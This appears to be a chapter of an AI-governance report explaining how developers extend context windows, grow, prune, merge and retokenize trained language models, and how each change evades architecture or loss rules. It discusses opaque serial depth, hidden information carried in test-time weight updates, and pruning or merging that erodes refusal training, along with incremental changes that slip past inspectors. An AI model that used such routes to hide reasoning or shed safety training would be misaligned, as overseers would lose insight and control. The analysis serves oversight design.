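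Kahn reported that Pachocki had promised more details of Astra's architecture, but the essay of September 6 does not mention looping or Astra's depth. Raschka wrote on September 9 that Astra was highly likely to use some form of looping, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. Pachocki's statement doesn't specify which layers OpenAI repeats, if any, or whether the number of passes is fixed or varies from token to token. It also doesn't specify whether "depth" means layers or individual operations, or whether the factor of two applies to the number of passes Astra normally makes or to the maximum. If OpenAI trained Astra with more passes than it normally makes, it could increase the model's hidden reasoning without training a new model.

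## Extending the context window

The proposed successor in the opening example has a context window eight times as long as the vetted design's. A developer can often extend the window this much by changing a few constants in the code and training the model a little more, without adding layers or changing how operations connect.

### How a transformer tracks word order

Attention compares a query with each key, and without further information the result would be the same wherever the key's token stood in the text. Most current models add that information through rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. The layer splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair *m* turns by this angle, in radians, for every token:

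$$\omega_m=b^{-2m/d},\qquad m=0,1,\dots,\tfrac d2-1$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in the vector and *b* is a constant called the base, commonly 10,000. The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* both turn, so their comparison depends only on the distance between them:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_m |q_m|\,|k_m|\cos\bigl((i-j)\,\omega_m+\varphi_m\bigr)$$

φ is the angle between the two arrows before they turn. With 128 entries per vector, the fastest of the 64 pairs completes a circle every 6.3 tokens, which helps the model tell neighboring words apart. The slowest needs about 54,400 tokens.

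The formula gives an angle for any position, and Su and colleagues listed flexible text length among its advantages, but the trained weights are less flexible. If a model trains on texts of 4,096 tokens, its slowest pair never turns by more than 27 degrees, and 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a circle. At 32,768 tokens the slowest pair reaches 217 degrees, far outside its range in training.

In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens on sequences of 4,096. Its perplexity rose from 7.2 to over 1,000, about as bad as an untrained model's. They explain that the attention score between two tokens is a sum of many waves, and training keeps that sum reasonable only at distances that occur in training. In an example they fitted, the sum stayed between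 about −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048 and exceeded 8,000 beyond it. A few scores that large can take nearly all of the attention, so the model also loses track of nearby words.

Training on longer texts alone extends the context window very little. After 10,000 steps, the distance at which one model could still find a hidden number had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

### Slowing the rotation, or removing it

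Chen and colleagues proposed **position interpolation**, which multiplies every position by the old length divided by the new one. To stretch 4,096 tokens to 32,768, the factor is 1/8, so the token at position 20,000 gets the rotation for position 2,500. This keeps every angle within the range used in training. The LLaMA model needed only 200 steps of further training to find hidden numbers anywhere in 32,768 tokens, though the test required a success rate of only 20%.

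Interpolation also reduces the angle between neighboring tokens, from 57 degrees to 7 in the fastest pair. This is probably why the extended model became worse at short texts. Its score on one set of yes-or-no questions fell from 76.1 to 64.7.

**Changing the base** adjusts some pairs more than others. Raising *b* from 10,000 to about 82,700 slows the slowest pair eightfold and leaves the fastest unchanged. Developers usually have to find the best value by trial and error.

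**YaRN**, from Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), adjusts each pair according to how many circles it completes within the original length. Pairs that complete more than 32 keep their speed, pairs that complete less than one slow down by the full factor, and those in between slow down by part of it. In the example, 21 pairs stay unchanged, 18 slow down fully and 25 slow down partly. YaRN also multiplies all the attention scores by a constant, which puts more of the attention weight on the best matches.

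The table gives the factor by which three of the pairs slow down when a developer stretches the context eightfold.

| Pair | Tokens per circle before | Interpolation | New base | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 6.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 628 | 8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Slowest | 54,400 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Peng and colleagues also describe a version that needs no training. The software changes the factor as the text grows past the trained length, and this alone can more than double the usable context.

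**DroPE** removes the position encoding altogether. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, argue that every method of slowing the rotation has to slow the slowest pairs by the full factor, which is a problem because attention heads use those pairs to match words by meaning. A model stretched with YaRN but not trained on long texts performed about as well as one that saw only the last part of the text.

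A transformer can work without position encoding because each token attends only to earlier ones, which gives the model some information about their order. But models learn more slowly without the encoding. Gelberg and colleagues therefore developed DroPE, which pre-trains a model with rotary encoding, removes the encoding, and then trains the model briefly on texts of the original length. Olmo Hybrid's developers also removed the encoding late in training. On a test of finding facts hidden in long texts, a 360-million-parameter model scored 74.9% with DroPE and 48.3% with YaRN. Only the DroPE version had additional training, which gave it an advantage in this comparison.

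### What an extension costs

| Model | Method | Context | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | YaRN | 4,096 to 131,072 | 600 steps, roughly 0.1% of the pre-training data |
| SmolLM 360M | DroPE | 2,048, then tested on longer texts | 0.8% of the pre-training data to regain 95% of its scores |
| DeepSeek-V3 | YaRN | 4,096 to 131,072 | 2,000 steps, 4.5% of the pre-training chip time |

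The method works on models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its developers extended the context to about 32,000 tokens and then to about 128,000, in two phases of 1,000 steps each. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this took 119,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.66 million for pre-training. The batch sizes imply about 126 billion tokens, or 0.85% of the pre-training total. The extension's share of chip time is larger because attention takes more work per token in a long text.

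Like converting attention layers, extending the context window takes far less compute than the European Commission's one-third threshold, and a developer could do it soon after an inspection.

### How much of the window models use

By 2026, leading models accepted up to a million tokens, but it is less clear how well they use inputs that long. Even developers sometimes report that a model works best on inputs shorter than its maximum. For example, *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes a model that could in theory process 64,000 tokens but was most reliable within 16,000.

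Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tried to separate the effect of a text's length from the effect of its content. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the code. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, the model answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the rest was similar sentences about other codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to 11–21%.

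The low figures exaggerate the problem, because the text seems to give no indication of which of two codes for the river is right. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens without such contradictions, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher. Liu also tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters on this task. Still, the results help explain why other studies disagree. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that a Claude model could look up unambiguous facts throughout 97.5% of its window, while *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes models that do well up to some length and then fail abruptly. The usable length depends on the task, so a token count is a poor measure of what a model can do.

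### The same graph with different constants

After interpolation, a model can answer questions about a 30,000-token document that would previously have made it produce nonsense. Its computation graph is unchanged. Chen and colleagues write that interpolation doesn't "modify the model architecture in any way", and they think the brief training only adapts the model to the new window. If so, the model already had the skills, and the old constants kept it from applying them to longer texts.

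Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the base is part of the architecture because nobody can run the weights correctly without it. That doesn't settle whether a new base makes a new architecture. Level 1 forbids the change and Level 3 allows it. Level 2 lets sizes vary, but the base isn't exactly a size, so a Level 2 rule would have to mention constants separately.

A developer could describe DroPE as another change of constants, even though it deletes an operation and Gelberg and colleagues write of adjusting the model to "the new architecture". Turning every arrow by zero degrees has the same effect as not turning it, so the developer could leave the rotation in the code and set all 64 speeds to zero. An inspector who allowed YaRN under level 2 would have trouble refusing this version of DroPE.

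The other positions avoid this problem but have their own. A limit on serial depth would hardly restrict longer contexts, since making the context eight times as long adds three serial steps per layer. That suits the purpose of the limit, because the added context mostly holds text that people can read.

A limit on pre-training loss would have to specify the length of the test texts. Chen and colleagues' extended LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.23 on books with 2,048 tokens of context and 6.77 with 32,768. The longer context lowered the loss by 0.066, as much as OpenAI's models would improve in three years at their pace before February 2026, although OpenAI measured that pace on different data. MIRI's draft treaty would cover an extension that involved training and improved the model, but its definitions conflict on whether it would cover one that changed only the constants.

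Under change control, officials could allow the extension but ask how long the texts in the original safety tests were. If the developer had tested refusals only on short conversations, the approval would rest on an assumption that no longer held.

### Other ways to handle long texts

Some developers do change the design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with a million-token context. These models merge the stored keys and values of several tokens into one entry, and some of their layers use sparse attention on the merged entries. At a million tokens, the larger model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. The developers call this an architectural upgrade, and it would count as a new architecture under level 3.

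At the other extreme, software can replace the earlier part of a conversation with a written summary and let the model continue. This requires no change to the model, and Redwood Research counts it as adding no serial depth because the summary is readable. But the summary may leave things out. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines how systems drop side constraints this way, which could include a user's early instruction not to delete certain files. Models might also learn to manage their own context, but according to *Context Language Models* (2026), existing ones are often poor at estimating how much of it they have used.

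A third approach stores the text in the weights. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a transformer whose attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it works as follows:

1. The model predicts each token in a block of about 1,000.
2. The software computes the error and adjusts the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers, as in ordinary training.
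3. The model reads the next block with the adjusted weights.

Before release, training also optimizes the starting weights so that these adjustments will help. On texts of 128,000 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter version predicted text slightly better than full attention and processed it 2.7 times as fast. But it retained the gist of a text while losing the details, and it retrieved a password hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Training was also 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length developers use for most pre-training.

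Tandon and colleagues present their method as continual learning "rather than architecture design", and its layers are nearly standard. Under a rule that restricts architecture but not the training recipe, this is a harder case than a new base. The optimizer is normally part of the recipe, but here it runs every time the model reads a long text. That makes it part of the deployed computation, though a diagram of the layers would not show it.

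A depth limit would not allow this version of test-time training. Each adjustment to the weights starts from the previous one, so a text of 128,000 tokens involves a chain of about 128 adjustments. Information from the last layer can also reach earlier layers through the weights, where no one can read it. Redwood Research considers simpler versions less worrying. In this version, training passes gradients through the adjustments, which could teach the model to store hidden information for later use. Redwood still thinks it is much less dangerous than designs that feed back hidden vectors at every token, unless the adjustments become very frequent.

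Gated DeltaNet makes the boundary less clear, because its running state can also be described as a small set of weights that the layer adjusts as it reads. The condition suggested earlier for such layers, that each update be linear in the state, would distinguish Gated DeltaNet, which meets it, from Tandon and colleagues' method, which does not.

| Method | Level 2 | Level 3 | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
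| Interpolation, new base or YaRN | Same, if constants may vary | Same | A few steps per layer |
| DroPE | New, but disputable | Same | A few steps per layer |
| Written summaries | Same | Same | Unchanged |
| Test-time training | New | New, if weight updates count as a block | Grows with each update |

### Would a cap on context length be a rule about architecture?

Suppose a rule forbade contexts of more than 128,000 tokens. A company could comply without changing the model by having its servers reject anything longer. *You don't need long context* (2026) defines the context window's size as the most tokens a model can process at once, whether the model or its "serving configuration" sets the limit. A cap would therefore restrict how a company uses a model more than how it designs one.

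The same was true of the number of passes in a looped model, which a rule on hidden reasoning still has to count as architecture. There is less reason to stretch the definition to include context length, because a longer context mostly adds readable text, while extra passes add computation nobody can read.

A cap on context length would do little to slow progress, because a company could have its model summarize the text so far and continue, or divide a long task among several copies. The cap makes more sense as a condition of approval, limiting the model to the longest texts on which the developer has tested its safety. As with loop counts, the company could log text lengths, and the authority would have to test open-weight models well beyond the advertised length.

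## Altering a trained network: adding layers, pruning, growing and merging

Extending a model's context leaves its layers in place, but developers also cut trained networks apart, add or remove layers, and combine several models into one. Suppose a company trains a model with an approved architecture, alters its structure and then trains it a little more. The company could argue that this is still the approved model, since nearly all its weights come from the original. An inspector who looked only at the altered model's computation graph might disagree.

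### Adding layers

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, turned a trained model with 32 layers into one with 48. Their method, depth up-scaling, works as follows:

1. Copy the trained model.
2. Delete the last eight layers of the original and the first eight of the copy.
3. Put the copy's remaining 24 layers on top of the original's.
4. Continue pre-training.

A token's vector now passes through layers 1 to 24 and then through layers 9 to 32. At the join, layer 9 receives vectors from layer 24, which it never did in training, so performance drops at first. Kim and colleagues expected a worse mismatch from stacking two whole copies, because layer 1 would then follow layer 32. The model recovered quickly with continued training and averaged 66.0 on six standard tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B, which supplied the weights.

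Before that training, layers 9 to 24 run twice in a row with the same weights, so the model is a looped transformer of the kind disputed in the Astra case. Once training resumes, the weights of the two copies diverge and the model becomes an ordinary 48-layer stack. A ban on loops would therefore forbid the model when the developer joins the halves but allow it after the first training step.

Level 2 allows depth up-scaling because the number of layers is a size. Opaque serial depth rises by half. Developers still use the method. *JAI-1* (2025), for example, describes extending a 40-layer model to 64 layers for a Thai-language system.

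### Growth that changes nothing at first

A developer can also enlarge a network without any initial drop in performance. Take a network with two hidden neurons whose output is 2 times the first neuron's value plus 6 times the second's. If an input gives the neurons values of 3 and 4, the output is 2 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 30. Now add a third neuron with the same incoming weights as the second, and halve the second's outgoing weight so that the two share it. The output is 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 4, which is again 30. In general,

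$$w_1h_1+w_2h_2=w_1h_1+\tfrac{w_2}{2}h_2+\tfrac{w_2}{2}h_3\quad\text{whenever } h_3=h_2$$

The second and third neurons have the same incoming weights, so their values are equal for every input. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced this method for image networks. Without further changes, the two neurons might also receive identical updates and never learn different things. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copy, unless the training method already randomizes the neurons. With the noise, the new network matches the old one only approximately.

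Researchers can add depth to a trained network by inserting a layer that initially passes its input through unchanged. This works with the ReLU activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. It fails with some other common activation functions. Adding depth is easier in a transformer because each layer adds its output to a running vector. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) describes inserting copies of trained layers with their output matrices set to zero, so each new layer adds nothing until training changes those zeros. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) compares this approach with SOLAR's by using each to grow a Llama model from 32 layers to 48.

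An authority that tested the model just before and just after such a change would find no difference. Anything the new layers contribute comes from later training, which a rule on architecture does not restrict.

Function-preserving growth also complicates a rule that treats equivalent graphs as one design. The rule works for a dense layer split into blocks, because each graph can compute everything the other can. But a network with three neurons can copy any network with two, and not the reverse. Unless the rule requires equivalence in both directions, a developer could add layers indefinitely and call every version the same architecture.

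### Cutting a model down

Pruning removes parts of a trained model, and developers usually follow it with distillation from the original. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) used Nvidia's Minitron method in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*. They ran 1,024 text samples through a model, ranked its neurons and vector entries by how strongly they responded, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. To make a version with fewer layers, they cut the block of consecutive layers whose removal least reduced the model's score on a common-sense test.

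| Original | Pruned model | Distillation tokens | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4B, narrower | 94 billion | 65.3 to 60.5 | 48.6 to 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4B, 16 layers instead of 32 | 94 billion | 65.3 to 58.7 | 48.6 to 16.8 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 8B, narrower | 380 billion | 69.0 to 69.5 | 56.4 to 58.5 |

Meta trained the original Llama model on 15 trillion tokens, so the distillation used about 0.6% as many. Sreenivas and colleagues also used roughly 100 billion tokens to adapt each original model to their own data, which raises the total for Llama to about 1.3%.

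Much of a pruned model's performance comes from the weights it inherits. In *Small LLMs* (2026), a model trained from scratch on 30 billion tokens averaged 55.5% on a set of tests. A model of the same size, pruned from a larger one and retrained on 30 billion tokens, averaged 69.4%, although the larger model had already been trained on 200 billion tokens. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) recommends training one large model and pruning it to make the smaller models in a family. Under level 1, a company that did this would need a separate approval for each model.

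Nvidia has also automated the choice of what to cut. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) started from a Llama model with 80 layers and 70 billion parameters. In each layer, the search could keep the attention, reduce its key-value heads, replace it with a single matrix multiplication or skip it. There were six options for the attention and nine similar ones for the feed-forward network, so each layer had 54 possible combinations. Across 80 layers, that gives 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.

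There are too many combinations to test, so the method first trains each replacement part separately to imitate the part it would replace. This means training at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 parts, compared with 4,320 if every combination within a layer were trained separately. The software then scores each part and picks the combination with the best total score that fits the limits on memory and speed. Finally, distillation trains the assembled model as a whole. The two resulting Nemotron models, with 51 and 49 billion parameters, kept 98.4% of the original's test accuracy after at most 45 billion tokens of training, 0.3% of what the original needed.

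Most of these designs break a level 2 rule, because skipping attention changes the connections. A level 3 rule would allow the skipping but might treat the single matrix multiplication as a new type of block. A depth limit would allow all of these designs, since every option is at most as deep as the part it replaces. An authority could approve the 54 options for each layer in advance and let the software choose among them, but it would still have to review the assembled model.

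### Merging models

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportion of each in the mixture. The models must have the same graph, and usually both come from one base model. Kim and colleagues averaged two versions of SOLAR that had different post-training. The merged model scored 66.6 on GSM8K, compared with 64.1 and 64.8 for the original two.

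*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, 2024) automated the search for good mixtures. Their program tries many mixing proportions, layer by layer, and keeps varying the ones that score best. It can also leave the weights unchanged and reroute the data, so that a token goes from, say, layer 10 of one model to layer 11 of another. With two 32-layer models and a path of 60 steps, there are about 10¹⁰⁹ possible routes. Akiba and colleagues reduced this number by putting the layers in order, repeating the sequence and letting the program include or skip each layer in it.

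They say that averaging keeps the same architecture and that rerouting may produce entirely new ones. Averaging passes even level 1, since it changes no settings. Rerouting fails level 1, but if both models use the same kind of layer, it only changes the number of layers in the stack, which level 2 allows.

Neither method needs gradient training, so both would count for almost nothing toward the European Commission's one-third threshold. MIRI's draft treaty is as unclear about rerouting as it is about a longer context, since both can be done without changing any weights.

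### Whether safety training survives

An approval based on safety tests of the original model is less reliable if the altered model behaves differently. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed 12.5% to 25% of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The original models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests, while the pruned models refused 29% to 51%.

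Some of that drop was general damage, since the models also lost at least 93% of their mathematics scores. The researchers did not check whether the answers that replaced refusals were harmful. How much of the refusal behavior returned after retraining depended on the data. Before it was altered, one model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples largely restored this pattern. The model retrained without safety examples refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

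Larger models can lose safety training too. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found that Nvidia's two pruned Llama models kept 84% and 86% of the original's safety score, which covers resistance to attacks, needless refusals and refusal of misuse. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the share of ability kept was almost uncorrelated with the share of safety kept (−0.04). The Puzzle models' 98.4% accuracy is therefore no evidence that they still refuse what the original refused.

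This may be partly because safety training affects some components much more than others. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that refusal depends mostly on the feed-forward networks, especially those in the middle of the stack, where SOLAR's join also falls. Moving more safety-trained blocks into a model without safety training sometimes made it refuse less often, so the effects of altering individual blocks can't simply be added together.

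Developers can limit the damage by protecting those components. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), a Llama chat model with 30% pruned wrongly accepted 35% of prompts after ordinary pruning, but 22% when the pruning spared the safety-relevant parts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, instead train a model so that its safety behavior depends less on a few neurons, which makes it more robust to later pruning. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, retrained a model that reads images and text so that it still refused dangerous requests when some of its layers were skipped (Bernstein, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, 2025). The underlying paper, *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024), concerns the layers that process images, so the result may not apply to the rest of the model.

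Distillation can transfer traits that nobody meant to transfer. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), students trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary task questions also picked up the teacher's value preferences, though the questions did not ask for opinions. This is mildly reassuring if the teacher is the approved original. But *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made safety-trained students more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports mixed effects when the teacher is a reasoning model. The students leaked less private information than ordinary instruction-tuned models but endorsed more stereotypes.

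Merging can destroy safety behavior without changing the graph. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse disguised harmful requests. The first graded 77% of requests correctly, and the second refused 88% of the disguised requests. They merged the two copies in four ways. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests, but they graded 12.9% or fewer of the medical requests correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. The refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as the grading training, so it dominated the merged models.

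*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports another test, in which averaging a safety-trained model with the base model it was trained from lowered its score on a toxicity test toward the base model's. Merging can also restore safety behavior lost in later training, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for doing this.

A structural rule would therefore trigger new safety tests in the wrong cases. It would require them for a new layer that does not yet change the network's output, but not when averaging two models produces one that has lost most of a safety skill. An authority that cares about this evidence should require new tests after any pruning, growth or merger, even if the graph is unchanged.

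### Ten small changes

Suppose a vetted transformer has 40 layers of ordinary attention, and the developer may alter up to 10% of the layers without a new approval. In each of ten updates, the developer replaces the attention in four more layers with linear attention, which takes little training. Each update changes only 10% of the layers compared with the previous model, but the total change from the vetted model grows from 10% to 100%, and after the tenth update no ordinary attention is left.

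Nvidia has followed a real chain of this kind. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, shrank a model from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters in three rounds:

| Round | Main cut | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert weights to 75% of the original | 24 billion tokens |
| 2 | Expert weights to 60% of the original | 43.2 billion tokens |
| 3 | Experts used per token to 50% of the original | 52.8 billion tokens |

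Under a rule that allowed cuts of up to 25% in the expert weights, the second round would pass if the inspector compared it with the first round's model, since 75 to 60 is a 20% cut, but fail if the inspector compared it with the original, since the total cut is 40%. After further training, the final model's average accuracy was 70.7%, against 71.9% for the original. The main benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar abilities, but not refusals.

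Safety losses can accumulate in the same way. If a model refuses 97% of unsafe requests and each of ten updates preserves 98% of its refusals, the last version refuses 0.97 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 79%. Dhoka and colleagues estimate that their tests, which used 150 to 300 items each, had an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points. A test of that size could not reliably detect the two-point loss from a single update, but it could probably detect the total loss of 18 points. An authority that compared each model only with the previous one might therefore find all ten updates acceptable.

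Steps of the same size can also have different effects. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose refusals changed abruptly between 30% and 50% pruning. If a developer pruned 5% at a time, most steps might have little effect and one might cause most of the harm.

Measuring from the first model prevents this drift, as SALT II's fixed date did for missiles, but it has drawbacks. A developer who had used up the allowance would need approval for even a trivial change, and the first model would eventually be a poor standard for current ones. It would be better to measure from the last model the authority examined in full, not the last one it let through. With a total allowance of 25% in the 40-layer example, the first two updates would be allowed without a full examination, but the third, at 30%, would require one. If the model passed,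 it would become the new baseline. Of the ten updates, the third, sixth and ninth would then need full examinations.

Nvidia chose each cut by testing options on the current model, because earlier cuts change what later layers receive, but after each round it trained the smaller model to match the original. This gave a slightly higher average score than making all the cuts at once (69.05 against 68.48). An authority could likewise judge each change within the current design, but compare safety test results with those of the last fully examined model.

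A merged model has at least two ancestors, so the choice of baseline is less clear. If the developer could choose, a model that routes its computation through two approved ones could count as a small change to whichever it resembled more. The authority could instead compare the model with both and use the larger difference.

Even comparing a model with a fixed baseline would not detect that a developer had grown it from 32 layers to 48, trained it, and pruned it back to 32. The final graph would match the approved one exactly, and only the training records or new tests would show that these changes had weakened the effects of the safety training.

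## Replacing the tokenizer or reading raw bytes

A tokenizer runs as a separate program before the first layer, and engineers usually call it preprocessing, so a rule about a network's layers might not cover it. But the tokenizer determines the size of the network's input and output matrices, and some newer models perform this step inside the network.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

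Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An unaccented English letter takes one byte. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a tokenizer, starts with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary. It finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the combined pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants.

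Suppose the sample contains only the words "ban", "band" and "banana". The pair a-n occurs four times, more than any other, so the first merge creates the token "an" and turns "banana" into b-an-an-a. The most common pair is now b-an, which occurs three times, so the second merge creates "ban". The three words now take six tokens instead of 13, and the vocabulary has grown to 258. To split a new word such as "bandana", the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order and produces ban-d-an-a.

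The network's embedding table stores a vector for every token, and its output layer computes a score for every token. Each is a matrix with *V* × *d* weights, where *V* is the number of tokens and *d* is the width of the vectors, though some models use one matrix for both. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) trains a small model with 8,000 tokens and a width of 1,024. Its single shared matrix has 8.2 million weights, about 2% of the model. If the other layers stayed the same, Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would increase the matrix to 131 million weights, or 29% of the model.

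*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) analyzes models from an experiment that combined one 24-layer network with 85 tokenizers. The models range from 0.98 to 1.60 billion weights, so the vocabulary accounts for at least 39% of the largest model's weights.

### Changing the tokenizer of a trained model

Developers often extend a model's vocabulary to adapt it to a new language or subject, according to *HYPEROFA* (2025). The middle layers can stay unchanged, and tokens in both vocabularies can keep their vectors, but new tokens need new ones. A common shortcut is to blend the vectors of similar existing tokens and then continue training.

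*Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) introduced a hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for another network) for this. It is trained on randomly sampled tokenizers until it can predict suitable vectors for any tokenizer. After this one-time training, the developer can switch tokenizers without training the model again.

With the first version, the model lost some ability in the switch. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes a later version that learned to make the model imitate its behavior before the switch, instead of only predicting text well. After one such switch, the model scored 74.0 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with the later version and 67.5 with the first.

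If the new vocabulary is the same size as the old one, the computation graph stays identical and the switch passes even level 1. Yet much of the network may have new weights, and the new tokenizer splits every text differently. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the way a tokenizer splits a prompt can bias a model's answer. An authority would therefore have reason to repeat safety tests after a switch.

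### Perplexity per token and bits per byte

A limit on pre-training loss, such as the one Pachocki suggests, needs a unit that works for models with different tokenizers. Perplexity per token does not. Suppose two models read the same text of 12 bytes:

| Model | Tokens | Probability of each token | Perplexity | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/16 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
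| B | 6 | 1/4 | 4 | 12 | 1 |

Both models give the whole text a probability of 1 in 4,096, so they predict it equally well. A rule that forbade perplexities below 10 would still block B and allow A. B's developer could comply by switching to longer tokens.

Bits per byte corrects this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2\times\text{bytes}}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\text{bits per token}$$

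Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the correction isn't fully neutral either. An untrained model gives each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, so it needs about log₂ *V* bits per token. A model that reads single bytes therefore scores about 8 bits per byte. With Llama 3's vocabulary, an untrained model needs about 17 bits per token, and a token averages 4.4 bytes, so it scores about 3.9 bits per byte. Neither model has learned anything, but the second scores much better because its tokenizer already reflects which strings are common.

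Bits per byte therefore measures how well the tokenizer and the network together predict text, not how capable the network is. Among the models with 85 tokenizers, it explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on any of four tests of grammar, mathematics and coding. This is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because the test scores were noisy and models with the same layers and training documents probably differed little in ability.

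The testing procedure can matter more than the tokenizer. On computer code, Maliyawala and Lisal's tokenized model scored 0.600 bits per byte on texts within its training length and 0.843 on longer ones. A limit that forbade scores below 0.7 would block the model only if it were tested on the shorter texts.

### Models that read bytes

The simplest alternative to a tokenizer is to train a model directly on bytes, as with ByT5. This makes the embedding table tiny, but the layers have to run about four times as often for the same text. With equal computing power, a byte-level model has to be smaller or process less text. Most newer designs avoid some of this extra computation by grouping the bytes into patches inside the system. A small encoder turns each patch into one vector, a large transformer processes those vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes.

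**Fixed patches.** Maliyawala and Lisal trained a byte-level model that groups every four bytes and a tokenized model on the same 10 billion bytes, with nearly equal compute. The byte-level model needed 4.9% more bits per byte on ordinary text and 9.3% more on code. They trained only one pair, at about 350 million parameters.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, describes a model that groups bytes into patches. A separate model with 100 million parameters estimates how hard each byte is to predict, and a new patch starts where the uncertainty passes a threshold. After a question about who composed *The Magic Flute*, for instance, the "M" in "Mozart" is hard to predict but the remaining letters are easy. With 8 billion parameters and the same training compute, the main model averaged 61.1 on seven tests, compared with 60.0 for a Llama 3 design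 with a tokenizer. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the threshold for the tests, which improved the scores but required more computation.

**Learned boundaries.** Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, built H-Net, which learns where to cut while it learns to predict text. From the vectors of neighboring bytes, it computes

$$p_t=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\cos(q_t,k_{t-1})\bigr)$$

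and starts a new patch when *p* is at least 1/2. Here *q* and *k* are learned projections of the current and previous byte's vectors, so a cut falls where they point in clearly different directions. The patches came out at 4.8 bytes on average, close to the 4.6 of GPT-2's tokenizer. A two-stage version groups the patches again into larger ones. All four models in the table had the same data and almost the same compute.

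| Model | Bits per byte | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with tokenizer | 0.756 | 53.3 |
| Transformer on plain bytes | 0.859 | 44.1 |
| H-Net, one stage | 0.755 | 53.6 |
| H-Net, two stages | 0.743 | 55.5 |

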